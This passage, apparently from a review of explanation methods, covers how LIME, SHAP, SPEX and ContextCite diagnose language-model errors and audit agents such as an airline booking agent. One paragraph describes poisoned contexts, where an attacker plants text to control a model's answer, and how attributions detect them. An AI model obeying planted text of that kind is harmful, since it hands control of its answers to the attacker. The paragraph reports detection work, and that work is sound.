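| An unnatural prompt | Remove whole sentences, or rewrite the text so that it still reads normally |
| Parts that work together | Query every combination of the suspected parts |

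Text with words removed is unlike most of what a language model learned from, so the model's response to it may not reflect how it behaves in normal use. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text and reports more stable and plausible explanations than LIME gives. But the new words add their own meaning, so replacing "never" with "always" tests a different sentence rather than the effect of removing "never".

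Interactions between words can help explain a model's error. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever could only strain the person who pulls it. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two appearances of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both appearances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

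Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8% of the time. When the researchers deleted the prompt's final sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, its accuracy rose to 20.8%. Deleting the sentence gives stronger evidence than masking a word because the shorter prompt still reads normally. But in both cases the researchers already knew the answer was wrong, so the surrogate helped explain the fault but didn't detect it.

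ContextCite comes closer to detection, but through its attributions rather than the gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that they used the attributions to consistently identify poisoned contexts, in which an attacker has planted text to control the answer. They also used them to help a model check its own statements, reasoning that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences it is attributed to don't support it.

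### Agents and long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search engines or booking systems. LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time, but an agent's failure may build up over many steps. An agent booking a flight might misread the date early on and then make sensible choices based on the wrong date. A surrogate could match the model at every step without showing that the booking was going wrong.

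*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 read the log of each run and marked which of six rules the agent had broken. The agent had lost track of the situation in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and used SHAP to explain it. The attributions showed which kinds of mistake were associated with failure in general, but not what went wrong in a particular run.

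We can conclude less about SHAP from that result than it may seem, because SHAP was explaining the regression, not the agent. The evidence is also weak. The percentages imply 31 successful runs, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere.

An auditor can apply SHAP to the agent itself if the features are larger. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for the tools an agent can use, and *SkillShapley* (2026) for the steps of a written procedure that the agent follows. Each coalition of features requires a new run of the whole task. At about 23 cents per airline run, an exact calculation for ten tools would cost about $230 per task, and LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations would cost over $1,100. The auditor would also need a copy of the booking system, since the agent might otherwise cancel real flights.

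Even with unlimited runs, an auditor would have no fixed list of features to switch on and off. If masking one instruction makes the agent search for a different flight, every later search result changes too. The auditor can instead freeze the log up to one step and explain only the next action. Chaduvula and colleagues consider this useful if the auditor also records which actions were available and what the agent knew at the time, and can combine the steps into an account of the whole run.

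*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a benchmark for methods that rank the earlier parts of an agent's run, such as instructions, tool results and stored memories, by their contribution to a later behaviour. According to the paper, researchers can't yet compare these methods consistently across agents and behaviours.

A surrogate for one reply also misses the other replies the model could have produced. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a thousand replies, explaining a typical reply won't reveal it. The auditor has to find a dangerous reply first, by sampling many replies or searching records of real conversations.
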